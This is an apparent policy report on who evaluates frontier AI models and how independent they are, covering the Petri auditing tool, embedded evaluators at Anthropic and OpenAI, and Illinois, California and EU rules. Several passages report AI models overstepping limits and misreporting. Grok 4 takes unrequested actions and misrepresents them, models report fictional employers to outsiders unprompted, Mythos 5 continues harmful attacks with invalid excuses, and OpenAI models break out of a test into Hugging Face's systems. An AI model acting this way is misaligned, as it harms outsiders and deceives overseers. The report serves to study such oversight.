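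The conversation lasts up to 30 turns by default. The judge then reads the transcript, scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), and cites the messages behind each score. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and users can replace any of them.

Petri mainly tests a model for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users or seeking power, while Promptfoo mainly tests a company's application for weaknesses. Each can do some of the other's testing, but an insurer that wants to know whether its chatbot leaks addresses would need to write its own seeds for Petri.

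### What Anthropic handed over

On 8 May 2026, IT Brief New Zealand reported Petri's transfer to Meridian Labs. Anthropic wanted Petri to remain independent of any AI developer so that people would see its results as "neutral and credible". Meridian now develops Petri with UK AISI's red team. Kai Fronsdal, the first author of Petri's original report, lists both organisations as his employers in a later paper.

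Anthropic's researchers still work on Petri. One was a senior author on *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Dish, an add-on that makes Petri's tests look more like real use. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. This gives it many chances to fix the faults that Petri is good at finding, so a Claude model may do better on Petri than on an unfamiliar test. Other developers can also use Petri this way now that its code and seeds are public.

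### Results on several developers' models

When Anthropic first released Petri, it reported results for 14 models on 111 seed instructions. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic warned that the comparison was difficult because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated that it was being tested, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test.

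Other results in the release were bad for Anthropic, though a tool that ranks its developer's newest model first invites suspicion. Claude Opus 3 was one of the two most sycophantic models. In a separate experiment with seven models, Claude Opus 4.1 was the most likely to report its fictional employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked, and GPT-5 was the least likely. Some models tried to do this even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

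The second round, in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), was better protected against a biased grader. Anthropic ran 181 seeds with two auditors, one of its own and one of OpenAI's, and had judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score every transcript. Each target got 1,086 sets of scores (181 × 2 × 3). Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best overall, and about equally well.

Averaging three judges reduces favouritism but doesn't remove it. If the Claude judge scored Claude models 0.3 points too leniently and the other two judges were fair, the average would be off by 0.1. If all three judges favoured their own developers' models equally, the comparison between those developers would still be fair, but a model from a fourth developer would look worse than it should. Grok 4 came from a fourth developer, xAI, and Anthropic singled it out for deceiving users. Anthropic had evidence beyond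 the scores, because it read the transcripts and found that Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them.

Results from an organisation that sells no models are more convincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research, using software that UK AISI had built on Petri. In November, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used the institute's internal version of Petri to study an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted outsiders during a security test. In one simulated experiment, six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models often continued an attack that they called harmful when asked about it separately. Mythos 5 gave invalid excuses more often than any other model tested.

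A government institute published serious criticism of an Anthropic model based on tests with Petri, a tool that came from Anthropic. This is good evidence that Petri's origin doesn't stop its users from criticising Anthropic's models. It is weaker evidence that Petri's default settings are fair, because the institute wrote its own scenarios. The institute also had to leave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because that model recognised the simulation too often.

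### Assumptions that survive a donation

Anthropic's choices still shape what new users of Petri measure. The whistleblowing scenario, for example, came from Anthropic's testing of Claude 4. The examples in Meridian's documentation use one Claude model as the auditor, another as the judge, and an OpenAI model as the target. Users have to name the models themselves, but many will probably copy the examples and so use a Claude judge. Researchers have found that AI judges can favour their own developer's models.

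Some researchers select Petri's seeds and scoring dimensions more carefully. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of how models become misaligned, used only 101 of the 173 seeds and eight of the 38 dimensions, leaving out dimensions such as how funny the model is. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand and found that a judge that scored one dimension at a time agreed with people better than Petri's default judge, which scores them all together.

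The standard scenarios can also favour some models over others. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made the audits more realistic, the score for concerning behaviour rose for two Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, in rather heavy-handed situations that the realistic audits left out. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but often complied when the harm was part of routine work.

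The standard scenarios had thus made Claude look better and GPT-5.5 look worse than the realistic ones did, which is the error one would fear from a tool made by Anthropic. Deliberate favouritism is unlikely, since the standard scenarios also helped Google's model and an Anthropic researcher helped publish the finding, but a designer can bias a test without intending to.

Small changes to the setup can matter even more. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models cheated on impossible programming tasks. For one pair of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. Most of the increase came from a summary of the benchmark that accompanied the records. Giving the auditor real code as inspiration lowered scores, in one pair from 4.8 to 1.3. A Petri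 score therefore means little without the exact settings, and someone who wanted a flattering score could try many settings to get one. Because the tool is open, a critic can at least rerun the audit with different settings.

Petri still needs models from companies that may refuse to supply them for this purpose. Slater and colleagues first used Claude as the judge, but it refused to grade so many transcripts that they replaced it with three Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI's service also blocked GPT-5.6 from acting as the auditor in some of their tests of harmful requests. Like Promptfoo, Meridian warns users that such requests can get their accounts closed.

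### Public, nonprofit and developer stewardship

| | Inspect | Inspect Evals | Petri | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steward | Public body, with help from a nonprofit | Nonprofit | Nonprofit | Frontier developer |
| Who accepts changes | UK AISI and Meridian Labs | Generality Labs | Meridian Labs, with UK AISI | OpenAI |
| Who pays maintainers | UK government, at least in part | UK government and donors in 2025 | Meridian Labs and UK AISI | OpenAI |
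| Who picks the grader | Author of each evaluation | Author of each evaluation | User, with Claude in the examples | OpenAI, unless the user changes it |
| If the sponsor leaves | Several evaluators have reason to continue it | New tests and repairs slow down | Anthropic has already handed it over | A fork would lack the hosted attacks |

Inspect Evals shows that a publicly sponsored tool can still be left short of staff. In 2025 its maintainers at Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit under contract to UK AISI, asked for funding to double their capacity from 1.5 to 3 full-time staff, but budget limits and a new tax requirement cut it to 1.2. They expected to have less than 45 hours of engineering time for work that needed at least 68, and warned of a growing backlog of unfixed faults.

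Staff at the British and American institutes told Arcadia Impact that some evaluations crashed, while others failed without warning, for example because a tool was badly set up. Users had to repeat the checks themselves. Arcadia Impact asked donors for $50,000 to get through the autumn and received it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, directed $10,000 of grant money to the project but wrote that a large funder should be paying hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

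Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), the nonprofit accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance. Others can report a fault and send their logs, or list an evaluation that they host themselves. Having a nonprofit maintain the code therefore doesn't guarantee that outsiders can change it, though a small team may have good reasons to limit how much it reviews.

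OpenAI can afford more engineers than either nonprofit, so Promptfoo's users may get faster fixes and more new attacks. But one company that sells models decides which fixes and attacks come first. Inspect has the same permissive licence as Promptfoo, so its sponsors couldn't easily copy Suricata's foundation either, and the project will probably still need public or charitable money.

Large technology companies have also built testing tools themselves, without buying an evaluation firm. Microsoft's AI red team created PyRIT, and NVIDIA maintains garak. Both are open-source programs that send attacks to a model and flag harmful responses. Microsoft and NVIDIA also publish models, so they have much the same conflict of interest as OpenAI has with Promptfoo. But no customer lost a neutral supplier, because anyone who chose PyRIT knew from the start that it came from Microsoft.

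### Who can do without a commercial tool

The open tools matter most to people who can program and have time to design a test. If OpenAI let Promptfoo decline, a university or an outside evaluator could move much of its work to Inspect, Petri, PyRIT or garak. Such users can also check a commercial tool's results. If Promptfoo ranked an OpenAI model above a rival and several differently built tools ranked it below, these users would have a reason to read the models' responses. Because they can make such comparisons, OpenAI has some incentive to keep Promptfoo's defaults fair.

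An insurer with two programmers is in a weaker position. Inspect is free, but someone has to write the questions, choose the scorer and check that it works. Running all of Petri's stock seeds takes a few hours and a fair amount of money for model use, and most of the seeds have nothing to do with insurance. Promptfoo has insurance attacks ready to run. For this insurer, other commercial products are more realistic substitutes for Promptfoo than Inspect or Petri, so it still matters who owns those products.

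Companies that need a supplier to take responsibility for the product may also be unable to switch. A bank, for example, may want guaranteed response times and someone to call when a test breaks the night before a release, which a volunteer project or an underfunded nonprofit can rarely promise.

Open code also doesn't give its users the access that the best tests require. For their study of Mythos 5 and other models, Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning and run them with the cybersecurity filters off. A university can download Petri, but it would normally have to test the filtered product and see only the reasoning the developer chooses to show.

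## Outside evaluators on contract inside the laboratories

A developer can contract an evaluator to test an unreleased model or read the model's full reasoning without buying the evaluator. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, is an attempt to measure how much testing outsiders do and identify who pays for it.

The researchers listed every evaluation that developers cited in 75 public system cards and traced each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they found, 68% were internal. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card. The same evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some are funded by a developer whose models they help to test.

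A small group of charities, companies and governments pays for much of the outside testing. Some concentration would arise by chance. For example, if ten funders made 50 grants between them and chance decided who made each one, the three most active funders would typically make about 22, so a total of 35 would be hard to explain by chance. The researchers found that the actual funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. If one large funder withdrew, several evaluators could get into difficulty at once, and several developers would lose outside checks.

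The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses any test that a developer left out of its system card and any payment that neither side disclosed. A simple count also gives an afternoon's automated test the same weight as a two-month review. Developers have to test a model many times while building it, so the 68% figure is not a sign of misconduct. But most of what people read in system cards is developers' assessment of their own work.

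### Why evaluators want to work inside a developer

Until recently, outside evaluators often got a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage misses some of the worst risks. A model that pursues goals its developer did not intend could do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which evaluators cannot learn from the model alone. An evaluator inside the company could examine those procedures and check records of ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

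Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a safety test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside the laboratories itself. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar case. It notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, although on-site evaluation is common in other fields, such as nuclear power.

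In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside evaluators say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use. For example, if the connection allows 1,000 requests an hour and an evaluation needs 60,000, an evaluator with sole use of it would finish in two and a half days. If five evaluators share it equally, each needs twelve and a half days, and the model may be on sale by then.

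Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a developer had asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark that required the model to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said doing this responsibly would mean buying such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 40 test cases would cost $2 million to $4 million. One developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, where the systems belong to other people.

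Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators face short deadlines and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side". NSS Labs had a similar problem when CrowdStrike cut off its access to Falcon.

### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised more access for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish.

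Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, a London AI company that the consultancy Accenture had bought in January. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for the work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, Constantin (2026) puts the payment at $1 billion or more over five years.

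If that figure is right, Anthropic will pay an average of at least $200 million a year. An evaluator would need total fees of more than $2 billion a year to stay below the 10% fee threshold that some other fields use. Accenture earns far more than that, but Faculty alone probably doesn't. The people doing the evaluation could therefore depend heavily on Anthropic even though their parent company does not.

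Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, which would train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). According to Constantin, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe for business use, Accenture, its parent, would have more trouble selling its own consulting work. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. Accenture could therefore sell OpenAI's models if it fell out with Anthropic, but it would still have reason to avoid findings that put businesses off AI altogether.

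Under the standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A large contract and a joint business group are hard to reconcile with the rule about dependence.

Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier developers to pay into a common fund for independent assessments. This would weaken an evaluator's financial tie to the developer it assesses. An evaluator that criticised Anthropic could still be paid from the fund, as long as Anthropic had no say in who got the money. But the evaluator would still need Anthropic's permission to see the company's models.

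On 22 September, OpenAI announced a plan to let outside groups assess models during training as well as just before launch. It was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated the Hugging Face breach, but named no partner and set no terms of access. Its tentative plan to bring evaluators into its offices covered only the most sensitive work. The announcement was much vaguer than Altman's promise ten days earlier.

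### The dispute over publication

Soon after the promises about publication, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its account of the talks relies on unnamed people who knew about them. They said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time.

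*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, weeks after their public promises. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that the report did not describe all its arrangements. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked. If that applies to Accenture, which has the $1 billion contract, Accenture has less editorial independence than METR, which took no payment. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it would usually remove secret details, and evaluators could tell readers when it had cut a lot.

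Some of the companies' concern about secrets is reasonable. Suppose a developer discovers a training method that makes its models improve twice as fast. An evaluator would need to describe the method to explain why the risk had grown, but a rival could copy it from the report. An evaluator can also lose secrets by accident. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later searched its public systems for weaknesses, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

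A developer could abuse the same argument to hide an embarrassing finding, and readers couldn't tell. Letting the developer remove details but not conclusions reduces this risk, but only if the evaluator may tell readers what kind of evidence is missing and how much it mattered.

### What evaluators have been allowed to do since

METR got the closest access. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to treat a METR team much like employees. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. The table shows the terms of four arrangements.

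| Evaluator | Developer | Size of project | Payment | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | None, but free use of models | Anthropic may remove non-public information |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Five years | Reportedly at least $1bn | Anthropic approves reports by new evaluators |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months | – | OpenAI may request cuts and must confirm some staff statements |
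| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI may request cuts; nothing on internal-only models |

METR's project is the only one of the four with detailed public results so far. To find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

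Outsiders could not have estimated AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic without the company's data, and they can't fully check METR's estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what it means.

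METR's reviews of Anthropic's work give some grounds for trust. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI would speed up AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its criticisms included the small sample and the wording of a survey that Anthropic had relied on. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

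Anthropic gave METR deeper access after the criticism in May. This single case doesn't prove that evaluators can criticize a developer without retaliation, but it is stronger evidence than a promise would be. Anthropic might be less receptive if an evaluator's findings threatened to delay a release.

OpenAI's terms have also improved. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post on testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published results. Communications staff are employed to protect a company's image, so their approval is hard to defend as a check for secrets. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, describes a better arrangement. Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI may ask it to remove non-public information, but Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions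 affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version.

The main weakness is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it will have access to at least one. If it finds that such a model deceives OpenAI's staff, it can tell OpenAI and the board committee but not the public. The ban covers some of the most important findings, since Apollo's case for embedded evaluation is based partly on the danger from models used inside a company before release.

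Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's records. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

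This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. But employees may speak less freely if they know the company will be asked to confirm what they said, and if the company refuses, readers learn little about what the engineer knew. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce likewise describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings did not influence decisions. None of the published terms requires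 OpenAI to delay a model because of what an evaluator finds.

### When several developers rely on the same evaluators

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its outside testers included the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. METR and Apollo are again among the four assessors that OpenAI chose in November 2026, and METR also works for Anthropic's readers. The largest developers have come to rely on the same few organisations without needing to acquire them.

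The risk became more obvious in the summer of 2026. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents involving the three companies' models had a testing supplier in common, Irregular. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 4 August that "two external testing partners" had identified incidents in which its models acted outside the intended limits of a test. It blamed a combination of the test set-up, the controls and the models' growing abilities. Irregular could therefore have been involved in only some of OpenAI's incidents, unless both partners were using its systems. OpenAI also said that some cyber tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so an error in the test environment can be more dangerous than the same error in ordinary use.

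Sharing a supplier can make accidents less frequent but more likely to affect several developers at once. Suppose any supplier has a 5% chance each year of making a serious mistake in its test environment, and that the mistake affects all its clients. If three developers use separate suppliers, there is about a 14% chance that at least one has an accident in a given year (1 − 0.95³) and a 0.0125% chance that all three do (0.05³). If they share a supplier, both chances are 5%, which makes an accident at all three 400 times more likely.

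If Irregular's tests overlook a way for models to break into computers, every developer that relies on those tests may overlook it too, and readers may take the agreement between several system cards as confirmation. But because Irregular tests several developers' models, it can notice a new kind of behaviour in one and look for it in the others.

If a developer bought an evaluator that all the others used, the developer's rivals would probably stop using it, much as Google planned to stop using Scale AI. Labelled data was easy to buy elsewhere, but few organisations can test the most capable models for hacking or covert disobedience, so buying one of them would do more damage than buying one of a dozen red-teaming tools.

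The measures developers want to protect their secrets could make the shortage worse. Suppose an evaluator has 12 people qualified for embedded work, and each developer needs the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, about what METR supplied to Anthropic. The evaluator could serve four developers by dividing people's time. If each developer instead wants six named people who may not work for a competitor in the meantime, the evaluator could serve only two.

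More money would help, and METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But training people takes longer than raising funds, and developers compete for the same specialists. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face, which has direct experience of what an escaped model can do, is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming one of its evaluators.

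### Developers testing each other

Other frontier developers have the experts and computing power that most evaluators lack. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. Each report included findings unflattering to the company that wrote it. Neither company owned the other or paid it for a favourable result.

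The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies later came close to an agreement on further testing. A standing agreement would be more useful than a single exercise because each developer could check whether its rival's next model repeated an old fault. Covering unreleased models would make it more useful still, but those are the models each company most wants to hide from the other.

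Leniency may be a greater danger than exaggeration when rival developers test each other's models. Rivals have a motive to exaggerate each other's faults, but the company under test can defend itself by publishing the model's responses, and a tester caught exaggerating would lose credibility. If Anthropic publishes a harsh report on an OpenAI model just before the model's release, Anthropic can expect the same treatment a few months later. Both companies may therefore do better by reporting minor faults and discussing the serious ones in private. METR has no model of its own, so a developer can't retaliate against it in this way, though the developer can still refuse it access.

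Cross-testing is therefore best used in addition to outside evaluation. It may reveal technical faults that a smaller organisation would miss, and the developer can fix them even if they are never made public. An insurer choosing between Claude and GPT for its claims chatbot should put less weight on what either company reports about the other.

### How close access compares with ownership

A developer that owns its evaluators can put them to work on a new model the same day, while outside evaluators have to negotiate first. Altman made his promise on 12 September, OpenAI announced its agreements nine weeks later, and Transluce was due to start in early December. During a delay like this, a developer can train and use a new model that no outsider has seen. Standard contracts would shorten the delay, though Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms for a different reason, to stop developers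 from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

An outside evaluator with close access can prompt a developer to fix problems. In 2026 METR got deep access to one of OpenAI's internal safety systems and published the gaps it found, and OpenAI changed its practice. A team owned by OpenAI might have found the same gaps, perhaps sooner, but the public would probably not have heard about them.

Contracts can also let outsiders learn when a laboratory refuses access. Transluce will report what access it asked for, which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. If an employee on OpenAI's Promptfoo team asks to see a model and a manager says no, people outside the company are unlikely to find out.

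Although Transluce is a separate organisation, OpenAI must approve the people it sends and may screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. This is sensible when people will see secrets, but it would also let OpenAI keep out a persistent critic. OpenAI could also hire evaluators away, since having Apollo's team inside the company for four months gives it plenty of time to identify the best members.

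An evaluator who hopes to be hired by a developer may avoid upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessment also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period works best if it is long enough that nobody would plan a career around waiting it out, but a long one may discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

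Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI shows how close a contract can come to ownership. The company studies the internal workings of AI models, and its staff will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable without being bought.

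If the report is right, OpenAI is getting some of the same help from Goodfire without buying it. This work may be no more independent than a subsidiary's, and if OpenAI controls it closely, it is first-party assessment in the ISO/IEC sense. But Goodfire can still work for Anthropic or Google next year, which it probably couldn't do if OpenAI owned it. Goodfire's ownership matters more to its other potential clients than the independence of this one project does.

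Evaluators that take no payment from a developer can still depend on it for their next project. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating the terms of that assessment while it finishes its report on the pilot. Transluce has no fee to lose and OpenAI need not make any threat, but both will know that a harsh report could make the negotiations harder, much as @stake knew how important Microsoft was to its business. If evaluators had a legal right of access, as financial auditors do, they would not need the developer's permission.

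## What laws and standards accept as independent

From 2028, Illinois will give outside auditors a legal right to see a frontier developer's confidential documents, but only for a yearly check on whether the developer complies with the state's safety rules. California has passed rules for evaluators, but developers don't have to hire them. The European Union has the most detailed rules on who may test a model, but they are in a voluntary code. Each defines independence differently, and a testing company owned by a developer could meet some of these definitions when it tests a rival's model.

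### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and makes audits compulsory a year later, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). The audit rule applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

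Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may make the auditor read this material on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, with redactions.

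This rule clearly covers ownership, including partial ownership. Meta's 49% stake would stop Scale AI from auditing Meta, even though the shares carry no votes. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", and the rule mentions only the developer and the auditor. If a holding company owned both a developer and its auditor, neither would own any part of the other, so the wording seems to allow the audit. The Act defines "affiliate" to include companies under common control, but uses the term only to add up revenue. A court might still find that such an audit was not "independent", a word the Act also doesn't define.

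A bigger limitation is that the rule doesn't apply to the people who test the models. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and set up adequate internal controls, but doesn't have to run any tests. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act doesn't require those third parties to be independent. OpenAI could use Promptfoo's team to test a model and a separate firm to audit its compliance. Calling the team "third-party evaluators" would be legally risky, because the Act forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

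The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue. For the smallest developer that must have an audit, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity will probably deter developers more than the fine.

### California

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and the law states that no developer has to hire an IVO.

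The agency must consider whether an applicant has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses or that company's affiliates, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It must also consider how the applicant handles conflicts of interest. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company, as long as the fees don't depend on the result.

Developers have less reason to hire an IVO than under earlier versions of the bill. One version gave a developer a legal defence if an approved body had certified the model that caused harm. Under a later version, the developer was instead presumed to have taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Under the law as passed, an audit that follows the standards is merely relevant evidence. This weaker protection also reduces the reward for finding a lenient IVO.

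California's companion law, AB 1405, is binding. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the AI controls that state law requires must first register with the state. According to the text on CalMatters, a registered auditor may not take a job if it has an interest or relationship that would "reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. This test is wider than the one in Illinois because it covers business relationships as well as financial ones. An auditor also may not audit a system it helped build for the client. Licensed accountants can meet these requirements by following their profession's standards.

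### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and following the Code is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later.

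The EU definition of an independent external evaluator, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be free from the developer's control when it reaches its conclusions. California later adopted nearly the same wording but left out financial dependence. Under the EU definition, an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer could fail to qualify even if no developer owns it. The definition sets no percentage, so it is hard to know how much income from one developer is too much.

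Developers that sign the Code agree to have independent evaluators test their most advanced models for large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons. They should also give evaluators enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most tests.

A developer can skip outside testing if the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody may still release the model, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Buying one of the few qualified evaluators would therefore make it easier for a developer to say truthfully that it had found none.

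### Proposed laws and technical standards

The federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026 with support from both parties, would require assessments every six months by independent verification organizations licensed through the Department of Commerce. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) still listed the act as a proposal in November. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

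The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator must at least be able to put its own questions to the model, and ideally have access to the model's internal workings. It also needs enough computing power and time to explore, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. A developer's subsidiary might have better access than any outsider and still fail the standard because its parent controls how the results are presented, while an evaluator that nobody owns could fail because it gets only three days and an account with capped usage.

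ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, was written for things like lifts and pressure vessels. Its 2012 edition sorts these bodies into three types. A Type A body is an outside inspector with no stake in the items it inspects. It may share an owner with a company that makes them only if the owner can't influence the results. A Type B body is an in-house team that inspects only for its own organisation, such as a refinery's engineers checking the refinery's boilers. A Type C body also belongs to an organisation that makes or uses such items, but it may inspect for other customers if it keeps its inspectors separate from the rest of the business.

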